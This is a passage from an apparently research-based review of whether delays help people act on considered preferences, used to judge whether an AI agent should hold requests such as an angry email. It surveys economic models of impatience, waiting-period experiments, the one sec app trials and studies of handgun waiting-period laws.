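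How often a delivery delay changes a choice depends on β. With δ at 1, a delay changes a choice between 10 now and a larger reward later only if the larger reward is worth less than 10/β. If β is 0.6, the larger reward must be worth between 10 and about 16.7. Reddinger cites a meta-analysis that put the average β for tasks involving effort between 0.90 and 0.99, which lowers the upper limit to about 11 at most. The same meta-analysis found no present bias over money.

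Experiments typically carry out only one of a participant's many choices, picked at random, and Reddinger suspects that this understates the bias. In Reddinger's experiment, workers divided 360 counting tasks between two days a week apart, deciding once two days before the first day and again on that day. The estimated β was 0.895 when each decision had a 10% chance of taking effect, and 0.281 when workers knew that a decision would take effect for certain. At 0.281, a delivery delay could change choices involving later rewards of up to about 35. This is one experiment, and its lower estimate is far from the usual range. But an agent that sends an email on request makes the result both immediate and certain, as in the condition that produced that estimate.

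### Noisy foresight

Laibson later worked with Xavier Gabaix on a different account, in which people care about tomorrow as much as today but can't picture it accurately. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) gives the example of a driver who cares about avoiding a distant pothole but hits it because it looked smaller than it was.

In their model, a person forms a rough impression of a future event and combines it with what such events are usually like. The vaguer the impression, the more the person relies on the usual case. On average, their estimate of an event whose true value is u is

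μ + D × (u − μ)

where μ is the usual value and D = 1/(1 + noise variance/prior variance). The noise variance measures how unreliable the impression is, and the prior variance measures how much such events differ from one another.

In their example, swerving does the driver 2 units of harm and hitting this pothole would do 4, but a typical pothole does only 1. With a noise variance of 9 and a prior variance of 1, D is 0.1. The driver's average estimate of the harm from hitting the pothole is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3, which is less than the harm from swerving, so the driver stays on course. If a longer look cut the noise variance to 1, D would rise to 0.5 and the estimate to 2.5, and the driver would swerve.

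Gabaix and Laibson assume that more distant events are harder to picture. If the noise variance grows in proportion to the distance t, then D = 1/(1 + αt), where α is the ratio of noise variance to prior variance for an event one period away. An observer who saw only the person's choices would mistake D for a discount factor.

The choice between 10 now and 15 tomorrow shows how the two accounts differ. If the usual value is zero and α is 2/3, D for tomorrow is 0.6, so on average the 15 looks like 9 and loses to the 10, as it did with a β of 0.6. But suppose the person pictures tomorrow a second time, independently, and averages the two impressions. The noise variance halves, D rises to 0.75, and the 15 now looks like 11.25 and wins. Noisy foresight therefore predicts that a waiting period helps, as long as the person uses it to think about the choice. Otherwise, the 15 will still look like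 9 when they choose.

A delivery delay helps too, though only slightly with these numbers. A day ahead, the 10 looks like 6, and the 15, which is two days away, looks like about 6.4. So evidence that delivery delays work can't distinguish present bias from poor foresight.

More thought makes people's estimates more accurate, but it doesn't always make them more patient. Suppose Ruth's meetings with her manager are usually worth 5 to her, but this one would be worth only 2. If she has only a vague impression of this meeting, her estimate stays close to 5. As she thinks it through, her estimate falls towards 2, and the email looks better by comparison.

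The two accounts also differ on whether Ruth's second thoughts deserve more weight. If she has present bias, she may not be mistaken about anything at midnight and may simply care more about what happens right away. If she has noisy foresight, she misjudges the option and thinking corrects the error, so Sobel's defence of informed desires applies directly. But Gabaix and Laibson's agents would never pay to have fewer options, because they have trouble with forecasting, not self-control. Gabaix and Laibson note that real markets offer few products whose only purpose is to bind the buyer, and that experiments usually find only weak demand for them. If Ruth gives her Sunday instruction because she doesn't trust herself at night, noisy foresight alone can't explain it.

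### Evidence of noise

People who choose badly because they can't work out what a delayed reward is worth may know that they are unsure. In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber (2021) asked participants to value delayed food-delivery vouchers or hypothetical sums of money, then asked how likely each answer was to reflect their true valuation. Participants reported some doubt in 75–80% of their decisions. When they were in doubt, they valued a payment a year away much like one two years away.

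Enke and Graeber explain this as a pull towards a middling answer. Suppose someone would, on full reflection, value $100 in a week at $98 and $100 in seven years at $50, but their unreflective answer to any such question is $70. If they give their reflective and unreflective answers equal weight, they say $84 and $60, which makes them look very impatient about the week and rather patient about the seven years. Thinking harder moves their answers closer to $98 and $50, so a pause should make people more patient over short delays and less patient over very long ones. Consistent with this, distracting participants with an addition task made them more impatient over short delays and less impatient over very long ones.

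In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) asked people to value sums that involved no delay, such as $50 "shrunk" twelve times by 4% and payable immediately. The correct value is about $30.60, however impatient a person is. People still undervalued sums that had shrunk a few times and overvalued sums that had shrunk many times, which is the pattern economists had attributed to time preferences. Fitting the beta-delta formula to these answers gave a β of 0.85.

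So part of what looks like present bias is trouble with arithmetic. But Enke and colleagues found that this confusion doesn't distort experiments that delay both payments by the same amount, and Enke and Graeber found that people's doubts were unrelated to how they responded to such a delay. Enke and Graeber also estimated that allowing for doubt improved their model's fit twice as much as allowing for present bias, but the model needed both to fit the data. These experiments concern vouchers and money, whereas Ruth's difficulty at midnight doesn't involve calculating compound interest.

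### Projection bias

Neither account has much to do with Ruth's anger. The closest model is projection bias, in which people expect their future tastes to resemble their current state more than they will. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin gave it a standard form in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003). A person in one state predicts the value of something in another state as

(1 − α) × its true value in the future state + α × its value in the current state

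where α, which is unrelated to the α in Gabaix and Laibson's model, runs from 0 for no bias to 1 for someone who thinks nothing will change.

Suppose a hungry shopper is deciding whether to buy a pastry to eat after lunch tomorrow. A pastry is worth 10 to this person when hungry and 2 after a meal. If α is 0.5, the shopper expects tomorrow's pastry to be worth 6, pays 5 for it and ends up 3 worse off. Someone who shopped after eating would correctly expect it to be worth 2 and wouldn't buy it.

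Under projection bias, a waiting period helps if the person's state changes before it ends. The shopper would avoid the mistake if they waited two hours and ate a sandwich, but after a wait of exactly 24 hours they would be just as hungry and would buy a pastry for the following day. The change of state helps even if they don't think about pastries while they wait, so projection bias, unlike noisy foresight, can explain why a night's sleep would help Ruth.

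Delaying delivery doesn't correct the error and can create it. A hungry person correctly values a pastry at 10 when they buy it to eat at once, and overvalues it only when they order it for a time when they won't be hungry. Delaying the delivery of Ruth's email might not stop her from sending it, because at midnight she expects to still be nearly as angry at eight.

People also make this error in the other direction. Loewenstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which office workers chose a snack to receive in a week, at a time of day when they would probably be either hungry or full. Among those who would probably be full, 42% of the workers who were hungry when they chose picked an unhealthy snack, against 26% of those who had just eaten. Among those who would probably be hungry, 78% of the workers who were hungry when they chose picked an unhealthy snack, against 56% of those who had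 just eaten. The workers who had just eaten underestimated how much they would want an unhealthy snack later. Likewise, Ruth may underestimate at breakfast how angry she will be the next time her manager gives her work away, and a rule of always following her calm preferences would build in that mistake.

Loewenstein and colleagues show that someone with a single chance to buy a durable good is as likely to miss a good purchase as to make a bad one. When people have repeated chances, and buying is easier than undoing the purchase, they buy too much on average. They can decline on twenty ordinary days and still buy on the one day they feel unusually keen. An agent available at every hour adds to those chances, and a sent email can't be undone.

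A right of withdrawal lets people decide again once their state has changed, but by then they may have grown attached to what they bought. In one experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people who owned a coffee mug asked $6.37 for it on average, while people without one would pay only $1.85. The people without mugs guessed that owners would ask $4.39, so they expected ownership to raise the mug's value but underestimated by how much. Buyers who make the same mistake will overestimate how willing they will be to return a purchase.

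### When the seller reacts

These predictions assume fixed prices, but a seller who knows that customers can back out may charge a different price. Michel and Stenzel (2021), in *Model-based evaluation of cooling-off policies*, model a single seller whose customers may have projection bias. They compare a return policy with a mandatory cooling-off period, in effect a waiting period, in which customers register their interest and must confirm it one period later. They find that neither policy is always better for consumers.

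For example, suppose a jacket is worth 10 to people when they feel keen on it and 2 when they don't. Each state is equally likely every day, so the jacket is worth 6 on average. With an α of 0.5, people who feel keen expect it to be worth 8, and the rest expect 4. Each jacket costs 2.4 to make and arrives a day after the purchase.

With no policy, the seller does best by charging 8 and selling only to the keen half, who lose 2 each on average. If buyers must confirm the next day, only the quarter who are keen on both days would pay 8, so the seller earns more by cutting the price to 4 and selling to everyone. Customers then gain 2 each on average. If buyers can instead return the jacket free of charge on arrival, the seller's best price is 10. The only people who keep it are those who are keen both when they order and when it arrives, and they pay exactly what it is worth to them. Customers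 neither gain nor lose under this policy, so the waiting period is better for them.

If the jacket costs 4 to make, the ranking reverses, and customers do better with free returns than with a waiting period. Under the waiting period, the seller keeps the price at 8 because cutting it to 4 would leave no profit, and the quarter of customers who confirm lose 2 each on average. With free returns, customers still break even.

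The result depends on the seller having no competitors, and Michel and Stenzel acknowledge that competition can lower prices. In their main model, returns are free and customers learn nothing while they wait. The model is irrelevant to Ruth's email, which has no price, but it matters for shopping agents. Experiments that hold prices fixed can't show how a delay would affect shoppers once sellers adjusted to it.

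### Telling the models apart

An experiment can separate the explanations by varying what people know while they wait. Imas and colleagues had participants divide tedious tasks between an earlier and a later hour, where putting tasks off usually meant doing more of them. One group chose at once, and a second learned the options and then waited an hour before choosing. A third chose at once for work that would begin an hour later, and a fourth waited an hour before learning the options.

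If present bias is the cause, people who choose in advance should be at least as patient as those who wait and then choose. If noisy foresight is the cause, waiting should help only people who already know the options, because the others have nothing to think about. If projection bias is the cause, knowing the options shouldn't matter, but a change of mood or appetite during the hour's wait should. Imas and colleagues conclude that neither steady discounting nor present bias can explain their results.

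More than one explanation can be true of the same person, so a result that favours one doesn't rule out the others. The table shows what each predicts if it is the only one that applies.

| Model | Waiting period | Delivery delay | Right of withdrawal | Prompt | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady discounting | No change | No change if all options move equally | Useful only if the buyer learns something new | No change beyond the effort it takes | Choices stay the same however far all the options move |
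| Present bias | No change, unless the person can commit while waiting | Helps | Buyers put off returns that take effort | Helps only by adding effort | Choosing in advance works at least as well as waiting and then choosing |
| Noisy foresight | Helps if the person thinks about the choice | Can help | Helps if the buyer has a clearer view of the product by then | Helps if it informs the person or makes them think | Waiting helps only people who know the options, and they don't ask to be bound |
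| Projection bias | Helps if the person's state changes in time | Doesn't correct the error and may create it | Helps if returns are easy, but attachment works against it | Little effect while the state lasts | Waiting helps even people who don't know the options, if their state changes, and errors run in both directions |

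## Experiments that make people wait or pause before choosing

Premise 2 of the argument about Ruth's email holds that time between a request and its fulfilment helps people reach their considered preference. Experimenters can test fairly easily whether waiting changes what people choose, but it is harder to test whether people who wait choose what they would want on reflection. Most researchers instead count something easier to measure, such as how many people hold out for a larger reward or how many calories they order for lunch. These measures may not match people's considered preferences, since someone who orders a salad may later wish they had ordered cake.

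### An hour to think about tedious work

The waiting-period experiments by Imas and colleagues are the most informative, because they separate the effect of thinking about a choice from the effect of waiting. In the first experiment, they recruited 122 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, and paid them $20 for a session of about three hours. Participants counted the zeros in tables of 150 ones and zeros, which took roughly a minute per table, and chose how to divide the tables between two one-hour work periods. In one choice, they could do 40 tables all in the first hour, 60 all in the second, or some mixture. Other choices replaced the 60 with 50, 45 or 40. One of each participant's choices, picked at random, became their workload.

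Nobody could finish the session early by working faster or sooner. Someone who did 40 tables in the first hour had 20 minutes of that hour and all of the second hour free, while someone who put everything off had the first hour free and then counted zeros for the entire second hour. At that rate, postponing all the work left a person with 20 fewer minutes of free time.

Participants who chose at once assigned an average of 30.4 tables to the first hour. Those who learned the options and then waited an hour before choosing assigned about five more (17%) to that hour. Those who waited put all the work first in 73% of their choices, compared with 46% for those who chose at once.

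Waiting helped only people who knew what they would be choosing between. People who waited an hour before seeing the options didn't choose significantly differently from people who chose at once, so getting used to waiting can't explain the effect.

People who chose at once for work that would start an hour later put only 1.25 more tables first than people choosing for immediate work. That difference could easily be due to chance. It is about a quarter of the effect of waiting, though the paper's introduction gives 40%. Either way, learning the options and then waiting had a larger effect than choosing in advance, and present bias can't explain why.

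Imas and colleagues also fitted a model to the choices, with a β of 0.912 for present bias and a further factor of 0.841 only for people who hadn't waited. Apart from ordinary discounting, people who had waited gave a table in the second hour about 0.91 times as much weight as one in the first hour, while those who hadn't waited gave it about 0.77 times as much.

Doing work first isn't always sensible. When participants could do either 40 tables first or only 35 later, 45% chose the 40, apparently to get the work out of the way. People who had waited were somewhat more likely to choose the 35. The effect of waiting also shrank when postponing added no extra tables. These results suggest that waiting led people to choose less total work, not just to get it over with. But the first result wasn't statistically significant, and the second was too weak to rule out chance.

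It isn't clear how much anyone thought about the tables during the hour. In exit surveys, people mentioned cooking, television and a book. They could also have asked someone for advice, so Imas and colleagues repeated the experiment with 72 people in a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, where they banned phones and conversation but allowed streaming and reading. The average number of tables in the first hour rose 14%, from 29.6 without a wait to 33.8 with one. But the laboratory study had no group that waited without seeing the options, so the only evidence for that important comparison comes from the online study, which had about 30 people per group.

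Straight after choosing, the laboratory participants answered three puzzles that people often get wrong by answering quickly. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. People who had waited averaged 2.00 correct answers, and those who hadn't waited averaged 1.97. The hour's wait had affected only the decision they already knew about and had not made them more careful in general.

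If an agent tells a shopper to come back tomorrow to see three jackets, the shopper has nothing in particular to think about until then. The agent would do better to show the jackets today and take the order tomorrow. Holding Ruth's email until morning would also give her something specific to think about, because she already knows what it says.

### Flour coupons in Bukavu

The third experiment took place in a small grocery in Bukavu, in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. Imas and colleagues gave 258 customers a coupon for cassava flour, a staple food there. One group could redeem the coupon the same day for one bag of about a kilogram, the next day for two bags, and so on up to five. The other group had the same schedule, but starting a day later. In the first group, 34 people (25%) redeemed the coupon at the first opportunity for a single bag, compared with 11 (9%) in the second.

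This result is harder to interpret than the others. Customers who could redeem at once were already in the shop, whereas everyone in the other group had to come back in any case. Some customers may also have doubted that the shop would honour the coupon later. Imas and colleagues point out both problems. Most customers came in every day, and the result held after adjusting for distance from the shop, trust in other people and access to food, but this doesn't rule out either explanation. The experiment also had no group that waited without knowing about the coupon, so it can't show that thinking made the difference.

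The wait didn't make people more patient at every stage, either. Among those who passed up the single bag, customers who had waited redeemed their coupons 0.73 days sooner on average, and most of them stopped at four bags. Imas and colleagues attribute this to selection, because people in the other group who turned down a bag without a waiting period were probably more patient to begin with.

Taking one bag of flour today may also be the right decision for someone with nothing to cook tonight. The required wait prevented these customers, as well as those who would have taken flour on impulse, from getting any that day. An agent that delays every purchase would also delay nappies for a user who has run out.

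Imas and colleagues don't know how long a wait has to be, whether telling people to think helps, whether the effect wears off with repetition, or whether it extends to higher stakes or longer periods. Repetition matters most for an agent that someone uses twenty times a day. A person who has to wait an hour may spend some of it thinking the first time, but may learn to put in the request an hour early if the wait comes every day.

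### Wanting something more after waiting for it

People can become more patient without thinking any better about their options. Dai and Fishbach (2013), in *When waiting to choose increases patience*, offered students a chance to win either $50 or, 20 days later, $55. When the $50 was three days away, 31% chose the $55. When it was 30 days away, 56% did. A third group heard about the rewards when the $50 was 30 days away but couldn't choose until 27 days had passed. By then they faced the same choice as the first group, yet 86% chose the $55.

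Present bias can't explain why people became more patient as the money got closer. Dai and Fishbach suggest that people value things more after waiting for them, partly to justify the wait. If the whole category seems more valuable, the gap between the better and worse options seems wider, and the better one seems worth a further delay.

In one experiment, students in Hong Kong chose between a box of 12 Godiva chocolates and a box of 16 that would arrive 30 days later. Of those who chose at once between boxes that were 5 and 35 days away, 44% took the larger box. Of those who waited ten days before making the same choice, 76% did. The students who had waited also said they would pay more for the chocolates (HK$173 against HK$129 for the smaller box). But they gave these prices after choosing, so the prices may partly reflect a wish to justify the choice.

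Another of their experiments is stronger evidence, because nobody in it had extra time to think. Dai and Fishbach asked some students when they had last eaten Godiva chocolate, which made them feel they had been waiting longer for some. When students chose between a small box soon and a large box later, 66% of those asked the question took the large box, compared with 38% of those not asked. Other students chose between free slow delivery and $3 fast delivery of the same box. The question made these students less patient, and 48% of those asked paid for fast delivery, compared with 30% of those not asked.

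Whether a wait cools a desire may therefore depend on what the person is choosing. A shopper who has to wait before choosing between two jackets may hold out for the better one. If there is only one jacket and the shopper is choosing how fast it arrives, the wait may make them keener to have it and willing to pay for a courier. A seller could exploit this by reminding people how long they have wanted something.

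This probably doesn't explain the counting experiments, since nobody was looking forward to the tables. Imas and colleagues note that Dai and Fishbach's students waited so long that they could have learned something useful or changed in other ways. Both sets of experiments show that a wait can make people more patient, but only those of Imas and colleagues give much reason to believe that thinking about the choice is the cause.

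### Ordering lunch before getting hungry

Ordering food in advance puts the delay after the choice, not before it. In *Advance Ordering for Healthier Eating?*, VanEpps, Downs and Loewenstein began with 1,389 lunch orders from 394 employees of Humana, an American health-care company. Each additional hour between order and collection was associated with about 38 fewer calories. But employees chose when to order, so those who planned ahead may already have been more careful eaters.

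To test for a causal effect, VanEpps and colleagues made employees order either before 10 a.m. or between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m., and swapped the two groups after two weeks. Early orders averaged 568 calories and late ones 598, a difference of about 5% that fell just short of statistical significance. But even the late orders took half an hour to prepare, so the experiment compared a long delay with a short one.

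In a third study, 195 students ordered a free lunch either before a class or at the end of it, just before they received the food. Those who ordered before class chose 890 calories on average, compared with 999 for those who ordered at the end. Almost all of the difference came from drinks, side dishes and desserts, while calories from sandwiches were nearly the same.

Present bias predicts the larger effect found when food was available at once. Projection bias would explain the results if people ordered less because they weren't yet hungry. The students who ordered early were much less hungry (3.5 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale), but differences in hunger didn't account for a significant part of the effect. VanEpps and colleagues favour present bias, though they warn that a single rating may be a poor measure of the urge to eat. The students also had no sandwiches in front of them when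 they ordered, which may have weakened the effect of hunger.

Few people noticed that timing affected what they ordered. In a survey at the end of the second study, 87% of the employees thought they had ordered the same way early and late, and only 10% thought their early orders were healthier. People who don't notice the effect have no reason to ask for a delay, so very few users would request one if a company left it up to them.

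Brownback, Imas and Kuhn (2025) tested a waiting period with low-income grocery shoppers in *Behavioral Food Subsidies*. They let some shoppers choose their subsidy for healthy food, and introduced a wait before the shopping trip so that people would think about what to buy. According to the 2020 working paper by Brownback and colleagues, the two changes together raised healthy purchases by 61% compared with a subsidy that shoppers couldn't choose. That effect is far larger than any in the lunch studies, but it isn't an estimate of what a wait would do alone, because people may buy more vegetables when they have picked the vegetable discount themselves.

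### Six seconds before TikTok

The app one sec uses waits much shorter than an hour or a day. When people try to open an app they have chosen to use less, a pop-up makes them pause and lets them back out. In *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025), the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority tested a version of one sec on 269 teenagers aged 13 to 17. For two weeks the app only recorded their social media use, which averaged 3 hours and 19 minutes a day. For the next four weeks it also interrupted them in one of three ways, assigned at random.

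In the waiting group, the teenagers saw an animated prompt to take a deep breath, waited six seconds, and then chose whether to open the app. Their daily use fell by 36%. They opened social media 59% less often, though each visit lasted 40% longer on average. Some of the visits they skipped would probably have been brief glances, and they may also have saved up things to look at.

The pop-up both delayed the teenagers and asked whether they still wanted to go on, with a button for "no", so the large effect in these figures may not be due to the six-second wait alone. Separating the two effects would require one group that waits without a button and another that gets the button without a wait. The Danish trial had neither, because all three of its groups could dismiss the app.

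Teenagers in the planning group set a dial to show how long they intended to stay in an app, then confirmed or dismissed the prompt, with no required wait. When the time ran out, they got a reminder and had to do a small task to continue. Their daily use fell by 31%, almost as much as in the waiting group, and they opened social media 38% less often. The reminders and tasks may have contributed, but a question that people can easily dismiss seems to reduce use considerably without a compulsory delay.

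The third group had to say why they wanted the app and how they felt, and their use hardly changed. This is weak evidence that questioning people doesn't work, because the app asked these questions only on every fifth visit.

*Boosting digital agency through a self-nudge app*, a dissertation on the app one sec, describes an earlier six-week field study of 280 users and an online experiment with 500 people. In the field study, users backed out of about 36% of their attempts to open an app once the pop-up appeared. The online experiment separately tested three parts of the pop-up: the delay, the option to dismiss the attempt and a message that encouraged reflection. The option to dismiss had the largest effect. The delay also reduced use, but the message did not.

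Although anyone can close TikTok whenever they like, someone who opens it out of habit may never have decided to, and the button makes stopping as easy as going on. This limits how far the result applies to Ruth, who didn't dictate her email out of habit and whose agent did ask whether to send it. A button marked "no" will help a person who has no strong wish to go ahead, but at half past eleven Ruth very much wanted to send the email. For her the delay may matter more than the button, and six seconds is unlikely to be enough.

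The people who ran these studies had some interest in the outcome. one sec names David Grüning as its lead scientist and credits him and Frederik Riedel, the app's founder, with co-writing the study it published in 2023. Both also worked with the Danish authority on its trial. The authority recruited the teenagers itself, so its figures are more independent, but the participants were volunteers, and four weeks is too short to show whether they would eventually learn to tap through the pause.

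### When extra time changes little

Imas and colleagues cite work by Andersen and others in which time to reflect didn't change behaviour in two laboratory games. In the first, a dictator game, one person decides how to split money with someone who has no say. In the second, people can earn more by lying. Imas and colleagues also cite research by Kessler and others in which deliberation led people to divide money in ways that produced more in total. These games are closer to Ruth's email than counting zeros is, because the choice can leave someone else worse off. The results suggest that she might use the night to work out a more effective message without becoming any kinder to her manager.

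Even on a task with a right answer, a pause helps only if people use it to think. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin (2024), in *Manipulating response times in the cognitive reflection test*, report that a delay increased deliberation on puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. Imas and colleagues found no effect on such puzzles, but their participants waited before they had seen the questions. Other researchers tried brief delays and found no improvement, so making people wait a few seconds doesn't reliably make them think.

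More time to reflect isn't always better. In *Not Too Long, Not Too Short* (2024), 100 people took different amounts of time to reflect before they wrote a short comment on an issue. The best results came from an intermediate time, measured in minutes. Extra time helped people most if they would otherwise have taken less than that. A second study with 72 people compared four ways of encouraging them to take longer, including a fixed time frame and an alert message. All four made people spend more time, but none improved the quality of discussion more than the others.

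The finding fits Rawls's advice to stop deliberating when further thought is no longer worth the effort. It also suggests that a single waiting time for everyone is too crude. Someone who has already thought about a message for an hour gains little from ten more minutes, while someone who dictated it in four seconds may gain a lot. An agent that drafted the message would know how long the dictation took, but not how long the person had thought beforehand.

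### Whether people stood by their choices

People who have an hour to consider their options before choosing are expressing a considered preference, at least if they spend some of that hour thinking. By that standard, the counting experiments support premise 2. But Imas and colleagues compared different people under different conditions, so they never observed anyone change their mind, and they didn't ask those who had chosen at once whether they regretted it. They had to assume that counting fewer tables is better, which is reasonable, since few people would want to count more zeros for the same pay.

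The same assumption is weaker in Dai and Fishbach's study. Preferring $50 now to $55 three weeks later isn't a mistake, and they didn't ask their students afterwards whether the extra $5 had been worth the wait. If the students were patient because they overvalued the prize, those who waited may even have been more disappointed.

When people are offered the same choice twice, the later answer isn't always the considered one. Read and van Leeuwen had office workers pick a snack a week ahead, then let them change it when the week was up. According to VanEpps and colleagues, people picked more unhealthy snacks the second time. They had had a week to think about it, but they made the second choice with the snack within reach. A delay may therefore achieve nothing if it ends with the temptation in front of the person.

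The lunch study with students came closer to measuring endorsement. After eating, 162 of the students said how much they had enjoyed the meal, whether they would pay $8 for it, whether they would have picked it from a longer menu and whether they would give it a good review. Those who had ordered early scored 4.10 on average and those who had ordered late scored 4.28, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups left about a quarter of their food. In the early group, 44% planned an afternoon snack, against 65% of the late group, so the early group don't seem to have felt deprived.

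These students ate about 100 fewer calories from the lunches they ordered, with no noticeable difference in satisfaction. Whether ordering early served them better depends on how much they cared about calories. Students trying to lose weight would presumably welcome the change, but the others gained nothing they had asked for. In the first Humana study, early ordering was associated with lighter lunches about equally among dieters and non-dieters. A delay that moves everyone towards lighter lunches may be good for public health, but it isn't tailored to what each person wants.

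The Danish teenagers' answers were similar. Their satisfaction with social media, well-being, sense of control and fear of missing out didn't change. The waiting group felt slightly less strongly that they used social media too much. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority takes this as evidence that using social media less didn't make the experience worse. But if the teenagers had been spending the hour a day they cut against their better judgement, one might have expected them to feel better for getting it back. The result looks less favourable than the one from one sec, which says its app "significantly improves life satisfaction".

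The difference may lie in who was using the app. The teenagers installed it because researchers asked them to, whereas one sec's ordinary users had decided that they wanted to be interrupted. Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024) followed 1,039 such users for 13 weeks on average. These users could have deleted the app in seconds, so keeping it that long is some evidence that they endorsed the pauses. But people who found the pauses useless had probably already deleted the app, so we can't infer from these users how the average person would feel about a delay they hadn't chosen.

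## Laws that require a delay or allow a change of mind

Unlike the pauses people choose by installing the app one sec, pauses required by law apply to everyone who buys a handgun or signs a contract with a door-to-door seller. The stakes are also much higher than in experiments with chocolates and counting tasks. But legislators don't decide at random who has to wait, so researchers have to estimate what people would have done without these laws.

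### How a change in the law becomes an experiment

*Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* explains why comparing states that have strict gun laws with states that don't is misleading. In 2020, Wyoming had 20.9 gun suicides per 100,000 people and Massachusetts had 1.8. But states with strict gun laws also tend to have fewer guns, and a comparison of states at one moment can't separate the effects of the two.

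Researchers learn more by following the same places before and after a law changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state introduces a waiting period for guns and its gun homicides fall from 6 to 5 per 100,000 people. Over the same years, they fall from 6 to 5.5 in states that don't change their laws. The best guess is that the first state's rate would have fallen by 0.5 without the law, so researchers attribute the other 0.5 to the law. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

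The guess can be wrong for several reasons. Homicides may already have been falling faster in the state that changed its law. Its legislators may have acted after an unusually violent year, in which case deaths would probably have fallen without the law. They may have passed another gun law at the same time. Buyers may also drive to a neighbouring state that has no wait, which makes the law's effect look smaller than it would be if nobody could avoid the wait.

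### Waiting for a handgun

In US law, a waiting period for a gun is usually a gap between buying the weapon and taking it home. In the terms used for Ruth's email, it is a delivery delay for the purchase, but it is also a required gap before the act for someone who wants the gun to shoot themselves or another person. In January 2024, six states and the District of Columbia imposed a wait on all gun buyers, and four more states imposed one on buyers of certain guns, according to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*. State waits ranged from 3 to 14 days.

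Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, examined every change in state waiting periods between 1970 and 2014. They expected a delay to work partly because a buyer's anger or despair may pass before the gun arrives. The opportunity to use it may also pass, and people who want a gun for a short-lived reason may not buy one at all. For each state s and year t, they estimated

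r_st = α_s + λ_t + βW_st + γB_st + δX_st + error

where r is the natural logarithm of the death rate. The term α allows for lasting differences between states, and λ for changes that affect the whole country in a given year. W is 1 if the state has a waiting period and 0 if it doesn't, B does the same for background checks, and X stands for other influences such as poverty, alcohol consumption and the age of the population.

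For gun homicides, β was −0.186, which means about 17% fewer deaths, since e^−0.186 is about 0.83. The standard error was 0.071, which gives a 95% interval from about 5% to 28% fewer. Homicides by other means didn't change significantly, so people don't seem to have switched to other weapons.

Luca and colleagues then studied the Brady Act, a federal law that introduced a five-day wait for handguns in February 1994. It created new waiting periods in 19 states, most of which hadn't chosen the change. The other states got no new wait because they already had one or could check a buyer's background almost instantly. The federal wait ended in November 1998, when a national system of instant checks replaced it. The estimate for this period was again 17%.

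That second result depends on separating the effect of the wait from that of the background checks the same law introduced. When Luca and colleagues left background checks and the other influences out of the model, the estimated reduction was only about 10% and could have been due to chance. Adding background checks alone brought it back to about 16%. The estimate for the longer period fell to about 12% when they let each state follow its own trend. Gun homicides were also about 7% lower than expected in the year before a waiting period began. This could also be chance, but part of the decline may have started before the law did.

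Their results for suicide were less stable. The main model showed 7% fewer gun suicides, but when they allowed each state its own trend, that reduction nearly disappeared and suicides by other means appeared to rise.

Edwards, Nesson and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun*, studied much the same laws and reported almost the reverse about which kind of death they prevent. They looked at changes in the length of delays as well as whether a delay existed, and included delays caused by licensing requirements. They found 2% to 5% fewer gun suicides, with no significant rise in other suicides. An earlier version by Vars, Robinson and colleagues (2015) put the reduction at around 3% and found no evidence of a significant change in homicide rates.

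*Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership, and Homicides* (Koenig and Schindler, 2023) compares states that already prevented immediate handgun purchases with other states during a sudden rush to buy guns. After the shooting at Sandy Hook elementary school in December 2012, President Obama promised stricter gun control, and many people hurried to buy guns while they still could. Online searches for gun shops rose across the country, according to Tilburg University, where Schindler works. Over six months, handgun sales rose less in the states that prevented immediate purchase, and Koenig and Schindler attribute this mainly to impulsive buyers. Homicide rates in those states were 2% lower by comparison over the same period, and lower handgun sales coincided mostly with fewer impulsive assaults.

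This design avoids the concern that legislators were responding to local violence, since the rush was national and the delays were already in place. It still requires that states with and without delays would otherwise have reacted to Sandy Hook in the same way. The 2% covers all homicides and reflects only the difference that delays made during the rush, so it doesn't estimate the same thing as the 17%.

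Later analyses mostly find small effects, and many can't rule out zero effect. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimated the effects of six kinds of gun law together, from the fifth year after each law began. With a waiting period, gun homicides were 1% lower (95% interval: 13% lower to 14% higher) and gun suicides were 2% lower (9% lower to 6% higher). The interval for homicides excludes a 17% reduction. Total gun deaths were 5% lower, a larger difference than for either homicides or suicides, which make up nearly all gun deaths. This mismatch is possible because the paper estimated each outcome separately, and it shows roughly how imprecise the estimates are.

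More recent work on suicide is somewhat more favourable to waiting periods. Arnold and Priestley (2025) found about 5% fewer gun suicides and 2% fewer suicides overall, according to ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a wait, as one would expect if some buyers cross the border to avoid it. Compta and Hadah (2025) found a significant reduction of 1.3 gun suicides per 100,000 among men, but no significant reduction in the population as a whole. Psychiatric News' *Requiring Handgun Permits, Waiting Periods and Licenses for Concealed Carry* describes a study of the years 1981 to 2024 that linked waiting periods to 13% fewer gun suicides, well above most other estimates.

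The research organisation RAND assessed 18 classes of gun policy and found evidence in its strongest category for only three, which did not include waiting periods (*Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows*, 2023). *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* cites a review that found "moderate evidence" that waiting periods reduce gun suicides. On balance, they probably prevent a few per cent of gun suicides. The 17% reduction in gun homicides is much less certain, because other researchers using similar data have found little or no effect.

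### Whose preferences the wait protects

If waiting periods reduced gun homicides, they would mainly protect potential victims, who have a claim to protection whatever the buyer would think a week later. Even a large reduction therefore wouldn't show what gun buyers want on reflection. If a wait stopped someone who remained determined to kill, the law would have succeeded without helping that person act on a considered preference.

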